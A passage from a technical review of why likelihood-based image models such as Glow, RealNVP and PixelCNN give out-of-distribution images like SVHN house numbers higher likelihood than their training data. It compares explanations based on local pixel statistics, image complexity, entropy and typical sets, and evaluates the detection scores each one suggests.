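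Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that their changes do not completely solve the problem. When the model was trained on CelebA and tested against SVHN, the cycle-mask and the bottleneck brought the two sets' scores close together, but the house numbers still scored slightly higher than the faces. Perhaps a house number is easier to predict than a face even from distant pixels, since its background often has the same colour from one side to the other. If so, the remaining inversion comes as much from the images as from the coupling layers.

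### What the training objective leaves open

One might suspect that flows simply lack the capacity to tell such images apart. Kirichenko and colleagues ruled this out by training RealNVP to raise the likelihood of one data set and lower that of another, with the objective

$$\operatorname{mean}_{x\in A}\,\log p(x)\;-\;\operatorname{mean}_{x\in B}\,\log p(x)$$

Here A is the target set, and B contains the images from the specified unfamiliar set whose log-likelihood is still above a chosen threshold, which was −100,000 for colour images. Training stops lowering an image's likelihood once it falls below this threshold. The flow clearly separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, CIFAR-10 from CelebA, and FashionMNIST from MNIST, whichever set of the pair was the target.

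Training a flow to give one unfamiliar dataset low likelihood did not teach it to do the same for others. A flow trained to favour CIFAR-10 over CelebA gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, and one trained to favour CIFAR-10 over SVHN did the same with CelebA. Flows can separate CIFAR-10 from a dataset they are trained to give low likelihood, but they don't learn to do this from maximum likelihood alone.

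Maximum likelihood training does not determine what likelihood a model gives to images outside the training set. For example, one density could be spread evenly over pictures of faces, including noisy and darkened ones, and another over an equal volume of smooth, structured images of every kind. Both could give the CelebA training images the same likelihood, but the first would give pictures of house numbers zero likelihood, while the second would give them the same likelihood as the faces. Kirichenko and colleagues formalize this in their Proposition 1. Let p be a bounded density, and take a finite training set and any finite set of OOD points. For any number c, there is another density p′ that equals p at every training point and is at least c at every OOD point.

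The proof moves probability from regions that don't affect the training likelihood to regions around the OOD points. We draw a ball of radius r around each training point. The probability inside the balls is at most u times their total volume, so we can make it less than one half by shrinking r. We keep p unchanged inside the balls and set it to zero everywhere else, which frees at least half of the total probability. We then spread the freed probability evenly over tiny regions around the OOD points, with a total volume of 1/(2c). The density there is at least ½ divided by 1/(2c), which is c. The new density still integrates to one, and the training likelihood is unchanged.

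The constructed density gives zero density to nearly every new image of the familiar kind, so a check on held-out data would expose it. A milder version would pass that check. Suppose half of a model's samples come from a good density for CIFAR-10 and half from one concentrated on house numbers. By the mixture argument of Theis and colleagues, this lowers the log-likelihood by at most one bit per CIFAR-10 image, or 0.0003 bits per dimension, compared with the good density alone, on both training and test images. Real flows are not such mixtures, because they don't generate house numbers. The argument shows only that a good likelihood on familiar images barely constrains how a model ranks other images, so something else must determine that ranking.

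### Features that all natural images share

Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at about the same time in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks* (2020), without analysing coupling layers. They argue that all natural images share certain low-level statistics, such as smooth local patches, and that these dominate the likelihood. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image, are biased towards learning these statistics.

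A score computed without a neural network supports this explanation. Schirrmeister and colleagues subtracted from each pixel the mean of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood, estimated the density of these differences with a 100-bin histogram, and summed the results over the image. This score ranked SVHN and CIFAR-10 images in nearly the same order as Glow's likelihood, with a Spearman rank correlation above 0.83, where 1 means an identical order. A small Glow that processed each 8-by-8 patch separately had a correlation above 0.95 with the full model. Among full Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, a very broad collection of small pictures, every pair had a correlation above 0.96.

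They also separated appearance from content by combining the Fourier amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. Amplitudes record how much coarse and fine variation an image contains, while phases determine where its edges fall, so the mixture looks like the image that supplied the phases. Its likelihood, however, followed that of the image that supplied the amplitudes. Across many mixtures, likelihoods had a correlation above 0.8 between images with the same amplitudes and below 0.05 between images with the same phases.

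A reviewer of *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks* objected that rank correlation measures only order. If y = exp(x), the two have a rank correlation of 1, but this does not measure how much x contributes to anything. The objection is fair, but the bits per dimension help to answer it. Schirrmeister and colleagues report that a Glow trained on Tiny Images needed 3.41 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10, while one trained on CIFAR-10 itself needed 3.40. Training the Tiny Images model further on CIFAR-10 lowered its figure to 3.36. Uncompressed values take 8 bits, so almost all of the saving comes from learning what small pictures look like in general, and at most 0.05 bits from learning what is specific to CIFAR-10. Removing the CIFAR images from Tiny Images made no substantial difference.

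One experiment tested the role of convolution by building a Glow from fully connected networks, which aren't given any information about which pixels are neighbours. Trained on FashionMNIST and tested against MNIST, this model was a much better detector than the convolutional version, with an AUROC of 0.81 compared with 0.15, even though it was a much worse density model of FashionMNIST, at 4.8 bits per dimension compared with 2.9. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of convolution, because the fully connected model had 8 steps per scale instead of 32, and its 1×1 convolutions were replaced by random projections that stayed fixed during training.

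### Scoring by scale and by ratio

Glow sends part of its latent vector out at each of three scales, so its log-likelihood splits into three contributions:

$$\log p(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\left(\log p_Z(z_i)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}\right|\right)$$

Here h_{i−1} is the input to scale i, with h₀ = x, and y_i is the scale's output. The model splits y_i into z_i, which becomes part of the latent vector, and h_i, which goes to the next scale.

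The contributions of the first two scales vary over a much wider range than that of the third, so they largely determine how the images rank. They also agree closely between models trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN. Across Glow models trained on different data sets, the average correlation was 0.99 for the full likelihood but only 0.26 for the third scale alone. When Schirrmeister and colleagues combined z₁ and z₂ from a house number with z₃ from a CIFAR-10 image and ran the flow backwards, the resulting image showed the object from the CIFAR-10 image. When they kept z₃ fixed and adjusted z₁ and z₂ to maximize the likelihood, the picture blurred until only its overall shape was left.

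These findings led to two scores. The first uses only the contribution of the final scale. The second is a log-likelihood ratio, which takes the log-likelihood under a Glow trained on the familiar images and subtracts the log-likelihood under a Glow trained on Tiny Images. The subtraction is meant to cancel whatever all images share. The table shows AUROCs for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, with LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, as a third test set.

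| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full likelihood | 0.088 | 0.517 | 0.693 |
| First scale (16 × 16) | 0.070 | 0.507 | 0.703 |
| Second scale (8 × 8) | 0.135 | 0.535 | 0.565 |
| Final scale (4 × 4) | 0.929 | 0.600 | 0.828 |
| Ratio, full likelihood | 0.939 | 0.668 | 0.892 |
| Ratio, final scale | 0.836 | 0.661 | 0.751 |

Both scores reverse the failure on SVHN but help much less with CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 differs from CIFAR-10 mainly in the kinds of object shown, so a detector of semantic content should do best there. What remains after the subtraction is therefore only partly semantic. The highest-scoring pictures from Tiny Images are further evidence of this. They were single-colour images under the full likelihood, while under the ratio they were mostly bluish, and only some contained birds or planes, which are CIFAR-10 classes.

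Another reviewer asked why combining the two ideas did not give the best result. The ratio on the final scale does worse than the full ratio on all three test sets. Schirrmeister and colleagues reply that the shared features are mainly in the earlier scales, so the ratio has little to remove from the final scale. That explains why there is no gain, but not why the AUROC on SVHN falls from 0.929 to 0.836.

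The two models in the ratio also need the same architecture. With a PixelCNN++ trained on Tiny Images as the general model, the AUROC of the CIFAR-10 Glow against SVHN dropped to 0.166. PixelCNN++ improves on Glow by much more on the CIFAR sets than on SVHN, so using it as the general model lowers the scores of familiar images more than those of SVHN images. Using general images from the same field also helps. On brain scans, with one type of MRI image as familiar and three others as unfamiliar, the plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.533. The ratio reached 0.683 with Tiny Images as the general set and 0.783 with MRI scans of all four types.

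Schirrmeister and colleagues got their best results by also using Tiny Images as examples of outliers during training. With this extra loss, even the plain likelihood reached 0.955 against SVHN and 0.849 against CIFAR-100. Lowering the likelihood of this very broad collection generalized to other data sets, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues had found that lowering it for a single data set did not. However, the detector now needs examples of unfamiliar images, a requirement the original recipe was meant to avoid.

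### Models without coupling layers

Co-adaptation between coupling layers can't be the general cause of this failure, because PixelCNN has no coupling layers and fails in the same way. The PixelCNN++ that Schirrmeister and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.126 against SVHN. Kirichenko and colleagues studied only flows with coupling layers, and hypothesize that many of their conclusions extend to others.

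PixelCNN explicitly predicts each pixel from its neighbours. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* tests how much this explains the model's likelihoods by comparing two versions trained on CIFAR-10. One is a full PixelCNN, and the other predicts each pixel only from earlier pixels at most three rows or columns away. Samples from the restricted version have plausible texture but no recognizable content.

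| Images scored | Full model (bits per dimension) | Local model (bits per dimension) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |

The local model reproduces the whole inversion. Access to the rest of the image improves CIFAR-10's score by 0.13 bits per dimension and leaves SVHN's unchanged, so long-range structure does favour the familiar images, but it only narrows the gap from 1.12 bits to 0.99. On FashionMNIST, widening the window from two pixels to five improved the score of clothes from 2.93 to 2.88 and worsened that of digits from 1.48 to 1.51, which also narrowed the gap but still left digits with a much better score.

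VAEs seem to fail for a related reason. *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (2021) presents evidence that the low-level features VAEs learn carry over between data sets and dominate the estimated likelihood. The claim about local features is therefore the part of the explanation that applies beyond coupling layers, which are one of several ways to exploit such features.

If convolution steers these models towards local features, flows without it should do better, and *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) reports that they do. On the two standard dataset pairs, it traces the inversion to PixelCNN, RealNVP and Glow, which use convolutions. Two flows built from dense networks, MAF and BNAF, showed the problem less severely, though under some conditions they too gave unfamiliar images higher likelihood than expected. A single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix was highly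 competitive with the deep models. It models only averages and correlations between pairs of pixels, so relying on low-level statistics doesn't by itself ruin a detector. Unlike a convolution, however, the Gaussian fits a separate correlation for every pair of positions, which ties it more closely to the layout of its training images.

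## Second explanation: simple images receive high density

When Kirichenko and colleagues changed the architecture, images of house numbers still scored slightly higher than CelebA faces, so part of the cause may lie in the images. House numbers vary less than photographs in several ways, and data that vary less can get a higher average density even from a model that fits its training data perfectly.

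### Less variance around the same mean

Nalisnick and colleagues worked out when an unfamiliar distribution Q gets a higher average log-likelihood than the training distribution P. They approximated the model's log density near a point x₀ by a second-order Taylor expansion:

$$\log p(x) \approx \log p(x_0) + g^\top(x-x_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_0)^\top H\,(x-x_0)$$

Here g is the gradient of the log density at x₀ and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes its curvature. Taking the average over Q and subtracting the average over P cancels the first term. If P and Q both have mean x₀, the gradient term averages to zero too, which leaves

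$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p]-\mathbb{E}_P[\log p]\approx \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\big(H(\Sigma_Q-\Sigma_P)\big)$$

where Σ_Q and Σ_P are the covariance matrices of the two distributions. Near a peak the log density curves downwards in every direction, so the distribution with less spread has the higher average.

To apply this to images, they used the constant-volume Glow, whose log-likelihood is a constant minus ½‖f(x)‖². They also treated the covariance matrices as diagonal, which ignores correlations between pixels. The gap then becomes

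$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{c=1}^{3}\alpha_c^2\sum_{h,w}\big(\sigma^2_{P,h,w,c}-\sigma^2_{Q,h,w,c}\big)$$

The inner sum runs over all pixel positions in colour channel c, and α_c depends only on the weights of the 1×1 convolutions. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the pixel variances in the three channels sum to 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10 and to 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. Since the CIFAR-10 sums are larger by 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5, and α_c² cannot be negative, the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the weights are. In the paper's words, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance.

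This explanation fits several of the paper's other results. If the sign of the gap doesn't depend on the weights, the gap should persist throughout training and in the average of five models, as it did. Replacing the Gaussian base with a Laplace or logistic distribution shouldn't remove the gap either, because the argument works for any log-concave base density. The explanation also matches the order of the data sets under the Glow trained on ImageNet, where ImageNet has the highest variance and the lowest likelihood, and SVHN has the lowest variance and the highest likelihood.

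Nalisnick and colleagues then reduced the variance directly by moving every pixel value closer to 128, which makes an image greyer. This raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. In a constant-volume flow that is linear and maps mid-grey to the origin, halving an image's contrast halves its latent vector, so the penalty ½‖f(x)‖² falls to a quarter of its value.

They call the expansion a crude approximation, and some of its assumptions are a poor match for real flows and images:

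- The means are only roughly equal. The largest difference in any dimension is below 38 brightness levels out of 256, but a typical CIFAR-10 pixel has a standard deviation of only about 63 levels.
- The second derivatives of −½‖f(x)‖² include a term for the curvature of f itself. Nalisnick and colleagues set this term to zero, as if the shifts were constants. In a real constant-volume Glow, neural networks compute the shifts from the input, so f does curve.
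- An ordinary Glow has a volume term that varies between images. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found that ranking CIFAR-10 test images by this term alone gives almost the same order as ranking them by Glow's full likelihood, with a rank correlation of 0.9975. For the base density, the only part that varies in the constant-volume model, the correlation is 0.588.
- A Taylor expansion is accurate only near x₀, and most photographs are far from the average photograph.

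### Contrast and smoothness

The diagonal covariance matrices matter most, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated in almost every image. The two-pixel flow with z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 5(x₂ − x₁) shows what goes wrong. Its log density is exactly quadratic, so the second-order formula has no approximation error as long as it includes the correlation. The curvature matrix is

$$H=-\begin{pmatrix}26&-25\\-25&25\end{pmatrix}$$

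In the training data for this flow, x₁ has variance 1, x₂ has variance 1.04 and their covariance is 1. The table compares three other distributions with the same mean.

| Test pairs | Variance of each pixel | Covariance | Average log density, compared with training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast, unrelated pixels | 0.5 | 0 | −11.75 |
| Low contrast, identical pixels | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.75 |
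| High contrast, identical pixels | 1.5 | 1.5 | +0.25 |

The first row has about half the variance of the training data but a far lower density. If we drop the off-diagonal entries, as the formula for Glow does, the predicted gap is +13.25 instead of −11.75. The last row has more variance than the training data but gets a higher density because its two pixels never differ, so smoothness affects this flow's density far more than contrast does.

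*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar case with single-colour images, each in a randomly chosen colour. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gave these images the highest likelihood of any data set tested, with an AUROC of 0.024, although the variance formula predicts that they should get lower likelihoods than photographs. Across the images, each pixel is uniformly distributed over the brightness range, so its variance is 1/12 and the sum over a channel is 85.3, well above CIFAR-10's 59.2 to 68.1. All of this variance is between images, because the pixels within each image are identical.

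Greying an image by moving all its pixels towards 128 reduces both the pixel variance and the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it can't be used to test which of the two affects the likelihood. Adding faint noise separates them, because it increases the differences between neighbours but barely changes the variance. Lu and colleagues used such noise to bring the likelihoods of SVHN's house numbers below those of CIFAR-10's photographs. SVHN's average pixel variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262.

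### Likelihood follows file size

Serrà and colleagues proposed a broader explanation, that likelihood depends on an image's complexity. They trained Glow and PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and scored a dozen data sets. Single-colour images had the highest average likelihood, followed by three sets of greyscale pictures with mostly black backgrounds: Omniglot (handwritten characters), MNIST and FashionMNIST. Random noise had the lowest, and TinyImageNet (small photographs) and TrafficSign (photographs of road signs) ranked just above it.

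They also varied complexity directly. They took images of random noise and replaced each block of pixels with its average, using blocks 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. The log-likelihood rose as the blocks grew. They conclude that complexity plays a major role, since only the block size changed. However, averaging also reduces contrast, because the mean of k² independent values has 1/k² of their variance. With blocks 32 pixels wide, each image is a single colour whose channels have a standard deviation of only 2.3 levels around mid-grey. The test therefore shows that some kind of simplicity raises the likelihood, but it doesn't identify which kind.

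Serrà and colleagues based their measure of complexity on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the image. Nobody can compute it in general, but the size of a losslessly compressed file gives an upper bound. They used the lossless formats PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF. Dividing the file size by the number of dimensions gives a code length L(x) in bits per dimension, the same unit as the flow's score.

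Across all the data sets, the correlation between code length and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST. Code length accounts for 81% to 92% of the variance in log-likelihood for the CIFAR-10 models and 56% to 61% for the FashionMNIST models. These figures come from pooling very different data sets, including noise and single colours, which makes a strong correlation easier to get.

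Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking only CIFAR-10 test images. They compared the rankings with two measures of simplicity, small JPEG file size and small differences between neighbouring pixels in a greyscale copy. For PixelCNN++, the rank correlation was 0.90 with file size and 0.55 with pixel differences. For a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, the figures were 0.76 and 0.49. For iGPT, a transformer that predicts an image's pixels in sequence, both were 0.73.

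The two measures overlap because smooth pictures compress well, but a file can be small for other reasons. A chessboard of single black and white pixels has maximum contrast and no smoothness, yet it compresses to a very small file because the pattern repeats. Faint random noise on a grey background has low contrast and small differences between neighbouring pixels, but the compressor must still record every random value.

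File size doesn't fully determine likelihood either. In Serrà and colleagues' tests, road signs tended to have smaller files than CIFAR-10 images, but Glow gave them lower likelihood, unlike house numbers, which score higher than the photographs. Flagging low likelihood detected road signs with an AUROC of 0.609, while flagging large files scored 0.356. CelebA showed the same pattern, with AUROCs of 0.621 and 0.414. So a flow learns something about its training set that a general compressor doesn't capture.

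The link between complexity and likelihood also appears in newer generative models. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds it in diffusion models, especially in the parts of the likelihood bound computed at low noise levels. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms it for rectified flows, which transform noise into images along a continuous path.

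### Subtracting the compressor's code length

If complexity accounts for most of the likelihood, removing it might leave a better detector. Serrà and colleagues score an image by

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

with both terms in bits per dimension. A higher score means that the image is more likely to be OOD. Suppose a photograph takes 3.4 bits under the flow and 4.6 bits in the compressed file, while a house number takes 2.4 and 2.7. The house number has the higher likelihood, but its score is −0.3 and the photograph's is −1.2, so S ranks the house number as the more suspicious of the two.

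A code of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2^−L, so the score is the likelihood ratio of Schirrmeister and colleagues with its sign reversed and a compressor in place of the Glow trained on Tiny Images. One could flag every image that the compressor encodes in fewer bits than the flow does. Serrà and colleagues mention this option but report AUROCs instead.

Their results for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 are below. The third column gives the AUROC of a detector that flags large files without using the flow.

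| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | File size alone | S with PNG | S with JPEG2000 | S with FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.483 | 0.683 | 0.757 | 0.736 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.414 | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.548 | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 |
| TrafficSign | 0.609 | 0.356 | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.931 |

On SVHN, likelihood and file size are almost equally bad detectors on their own, but subtracting one from the other gives a score that works well. This score also beats likelihood alone in all the other rows of the table, with every compressor.

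The CIFAR-100 scores are inflated. Serrà and colleagues compared each unfamiliar set with the flow's training images, so a flow that fits those images slightly too well scores higher on any other set. With FLIF, new CIFAR-10 images scored 0.618 when they should have scored 0.5, and this effect accounts for part of CIFAR-100's 0.736. With PixelCNN++ as the model, CIFAR-100 scored only 0.535. CIFAR-100 also shares some kinds of animals and vehicles with CIFAR-10, so it isn't entirely unfamiliar.

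The choice of compressor can determine whether the method works. For a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST and tested against MNIST, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000, even though JPEG2000 gave the best result on house numbers.

Subtracting complexity can also make detection worse. Kim and Yoon applied the PNG version to a residual flow. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.026 to 0.794, close to what Serrà and colleagues got with PNG. But when they trained the flow on MNIST and tested it against FashionMNIST, the AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.341. Clothes are more complex than digits, so they already received lower likelihoods, and the correction removed that difference.

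### The same trade-off in terms of entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, derive the advantage of simple data from a standard identity, without a Taylor expansion or any assumption about the architecture. Let q be the density of the unfamiliar distribution Q. Adding and subtracting log q gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p]=\mathbb{E}_Q[\log q]-\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\log\frac{q}{p}\right]=-H(Q)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p)$$

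H(Q) is the entropy of Q, the average negative log density of its samples under q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖p) measures how badly the model p describes Q, and it is zero only if they match. Writing the same equation for P and taking the difference gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p]=\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p)-\mathrm{KL}(P\|p)+H(Q)-H(P)$$

A likelihood detector needs the left side to be positive. Training helps by making KL(P‖p) small, and a large mismatch between the model and the unfamiliar data also helps. The two entropies depend only on the data, so training doesn't change them. If Q has much lower entropy than P, the unfamiliar images can score higher on average even though the model fits their distribution worse.

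Two Gaussians show how large the effect can be. Let P be a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and let the model match it exactly, so that KL(P‖p) = 0. Let Q be a Gaussian with the same mean and a standard deviation of σ = 0.5 in every dimension. Then, in nats,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p)=\tfrac{3072}{2}\left(\sigma^2-1-\log\sigma^2\right)\approx 977$$

$$H(Q)-H(P)=3072\,\log\sigma\approx-2129$$

and the gap is 977 − 2,129 = −1,152 nats. The perfect model gives the narrower data a much higher average density than the data it was built for. The gap is 0.54 bits per dimension, about half of what Nalisnick and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

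Unfamiliar data can have a higher average log-likelihood than familiar data even when most individual images are ranked correctly. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to show when a gap between the averages does mean that most are ranked incorrectly. If the unfamiliar data's average is higher by μ, and v is the sum of the variances of the two sets of log-likelihoods, then a random unfamiliar input outscores a random familiar one with probability at least 1 − v/μ². In the Gaussian example, the variances are 1,536 for P and 96 for Q, so the unfamiliar input scores higher in at least 99.88% of pairs, and the detector's AUROC is at most 0.0012.

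The identity also helps to explain why subtracting a code length works. Treat the compressor as a model R with probabilities 2^−L. Averaged over Q, the entropy of Q appears in both terms of S and cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[S]=\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R)$$

The remainder is the difference between the flow's misfit and the compressor's misfit. The compressor's misfit is the number of bits wasted on this kind of image, which depends on the format. This is one reason PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF can give such different results with the same flow and images.

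### What the averages leave open

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem infer that CIFAR-10 has higher entropy than SVHN because its images look far more complex. They didn't measure the entropy of any image set, since estimating entropy in thousands of dimensions is very hard.

The bits per dimension reported for real models give lower bounds on the other two terms. No model can use fewer bits on average than the entropy of the data, so the entropy of SVHN is at most the 2.057 bits per dimension that Nalisnick and colleagues' SVHN-trained Glow uses. Their CIFAR-10-trained Glow uses 0.33 bits more on the same images, so its KL(Q‖p) is at least 0.33 bits per dimension. By the same reasoning, its KL(P‖p) is at least 0.46, since it uses 3.464 bits on CIFAR-10 and PixelRNN uses only 3.00. Neither term is negligible next to the gap of 1.075, so the real case is quite different from the perfect Gaussian model.

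Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also point out that image datasets differ from their Gaussian example, where the narrow data lie within the range of the training data. Presumably no image belongs to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. If the two distributions don't overlap, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 gives house numbers zero density, KL(Q‖p) is infinite, and detection succeeds whatever the entropies are. Real flows give house numbers high density, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor model fit may be part of the problem.

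The identity holds for every model, including one that detects house numbers perfectly, so it can't explain why a trained network generalizes as it does. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the average ranking of FashionMNIST and MNIST by changing RealNVP's masks or narrowing its networks. The images and their entropies stayed the same, so the reversal must have come from the divergence terms. Low entropy gives simple data a fixed advantage, and the network determines whether KL(Q‖p) is large enough to offset it. If a flow mainly learns to predict pixels from their neighbours, those predictions also work on house numbers and keep KL(Q‖p) small.

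Kim and Yoon found a case that entropy alone doesn't explain. They trained Glow models on several image sets and tested each one on pure Gaussian noise, increasing the noise level until they could detect it from the likelihood. With the model trained on CelebA, the noise became detectable at about the same low level as with the one trained on SVHN, and at a lower level than with the one trained on CIFAR-10. They consider the entropy of CelebA comparable to that of CIFAR-10, so they attribute the difference to the divergence term, which their theory does not control.

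Lu and colleagues tested whether flows prefer simple images because their training sets contain many of them. They retrained models on only the tenth of CIFAR-10's training images with the lowest density, which are the most complex. The new Glow ranked the test images in almost the same order as the original, with a rank correlation that rounds to 1.00. When they trained a Glow on the single lowest-density image, its ranking still had a correlation of 0.89 with the original at one checkpoint and 0.84 at another. PixelCNN++ also kept its ranking when trained on the most complex tenth, but with a single image the correlation fell to 0.13. Lu and colleagues suspect that it overfitted that image's colours and textures.

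Before any training, Glow's ranking of images by density had a correlation of 0.48 with its ranking after full training, compared with 0.02 for PixelCNN++. Part of Glow's tendency to assign high density to simple images therefore comes from its architecture.

The way a coupling layer predicts pixels plausibly explains why training on one complicated image is enough. A single image has about a thousand pixel positions from which the layer can learn how neighbouring pixels relate. Even if the layer learns to expect large prediction errors and sets its scales accordingly, a pixel still adds most to the log-likelihood when its error is zero. A flow trained only on complicated images will therefore give a higher density to an image whose pixels it can predict more accurately than those of its training images.

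## Third explanation: density is the wrong quantity, or is wrongly estimated

Even a perfect density model can assign higher density to unfamiliar data than to the data it models. In the earlier example of two Gaussians with the same mean, an exact model of the wider one gave the sample from the narrower one higher density in at least 99.88% of pairs. Researchers disagree about whether image data sets resemble those Gaussians. If they do, density is the wrong quantity to threshold, and a better flow would not help. If they don't, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give house numbers little or no density, and the inversion is an error in the densities that real flows learn.

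### Samples avoid the densest point

The base distribution of a flow for small colour images is a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions. Its density is highest at the origin, but its samples lie far from it. A sample's squared length is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates that average 1, so its length is close to √3072, or about 55.4. The standard deviation of the length is only 0.7, so nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 units from the origin.

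The density at the origin is exp(1,536) times the density at radius 55.4, a factor of about 10⁶⁶⁷. Samples still almost never fall near the centre because the region there has so little volume. A ball of half the radius has 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the volume, or about 10⁻⁹²⁵. Even if the density were at its peak throughout that smaller ball, the ball would hold less than 10⁻²⁵⁷ of the probability.

Information theorists call the region where nearly all samples fall the typical set. It consists of the points whose negative log density lies within a small distance ε of the entropy. For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ in every dimension, the condition is

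$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left|\,D-\frac{\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right|\le\epsilon$$

which describes a thin shell of radius σ√D. The mean lies outside the shell, although no point has higher density. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) gives this as the reason that familiar inputs often get low likelihoods in high dimension.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, conjectured that house numbers are, for a flow trained on CIFAR-10, roughly like the origin of a high-dimensional Gaussian, where density is highest but samples almost never fall. That would explain why the flow gives house numbers high density but never generates them. Their model trained on FashionMNIST had behaved similarly, giving an all-black image the highest density of any input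 they tried but never generating one. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) states the practical rule that follows, which is to check whether an input falls in the typical set instead of looking only at its likelihood.

The theory behind the typical set concerns long sequences of independent draws. It applies to a single Gaussian vector because the vector's 3,072 coordinates are independent. Because the pixels of an image are dependent, the Gaussian shell is only an analogy for how images behave in pixel space.

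### Testing a batch for typicality

Nobody can write down the typical set of a trained flow, so Nalisnick and colleagues test for it through the likelihoods. They take a batch of M images and compute

$$\hat\epsilon=\left|-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(x_m)-\hat H\right|$$

where Ĥ estimates the entropy of the model. To set the threshold, they draw many batches of the same size from held-out familiar images, compute the score of each, and take the value that 99% of them stay below. A batch above the threshold counts as OOD. The test therefore flags likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low.

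In theory, Ĥ should be estimated from the model's own samples, but using the average negative log-likelihood of the training images instead made detection markedly better. In practice, then, the test compares a batch's average log-likelihood with that of the training images, which is sensible whether or not the typical set has anything to do with the failure.

The table gives the share of batches that the test flagged. It also flagged at most 2% of familiar batches.

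| Glow trained on | Batches from | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

The test catches every batch of ten house numbers but misses more than half of the batches of two. Averaging M log-likelihoods divides their random spread by √M without changing the average difference between the data sets. The average house number scores about 2 standard deviations above the average photograph, according to the bell-curve estimate from Choi and colleagues' AUROC. The 99% band reaches 2.6 standard deviations to either side, so roughly 70% of single house numbers would pass. When ten are averaged, the standard deviation is smaller, and the same difference amounts to 6.4 standard deviations.

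A filter in front of a classifier has to test images one at a time, so it can't benefit from batching. Batches make sense in other settings, such as the groups of particle collisions and denial-of-service attacks on networks that Jiang, Sun and Yu (2022) mention in *Revisiting Flow Generative Models for Group-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They also ran the typicality test on RealNVP with batches of ten. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the test's AUROC was 0.95 against SVHN and 0.81 against CelebA. For one trained on CIFAR-100, it was 0.98 against SVHN but 0.46 against CelebA, slightly worse than guessing.

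Larger batches don't help when the unfamiliar images have the same likelihoods as the familiar ones. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST gave NotMNIST, a set of letters, almost exactly the same likelihoods as clothes, and the test flagged 1% of the letter batches at every size. With a Glow trained on CelebA, the two CIFAR sets had average likelihoods closer to the training average than new CelebA portraits did, so no threshold could reject the CIFAR images and keep the portraits. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the test flagged only about a fifth of the batches, even with 150 images per batch.

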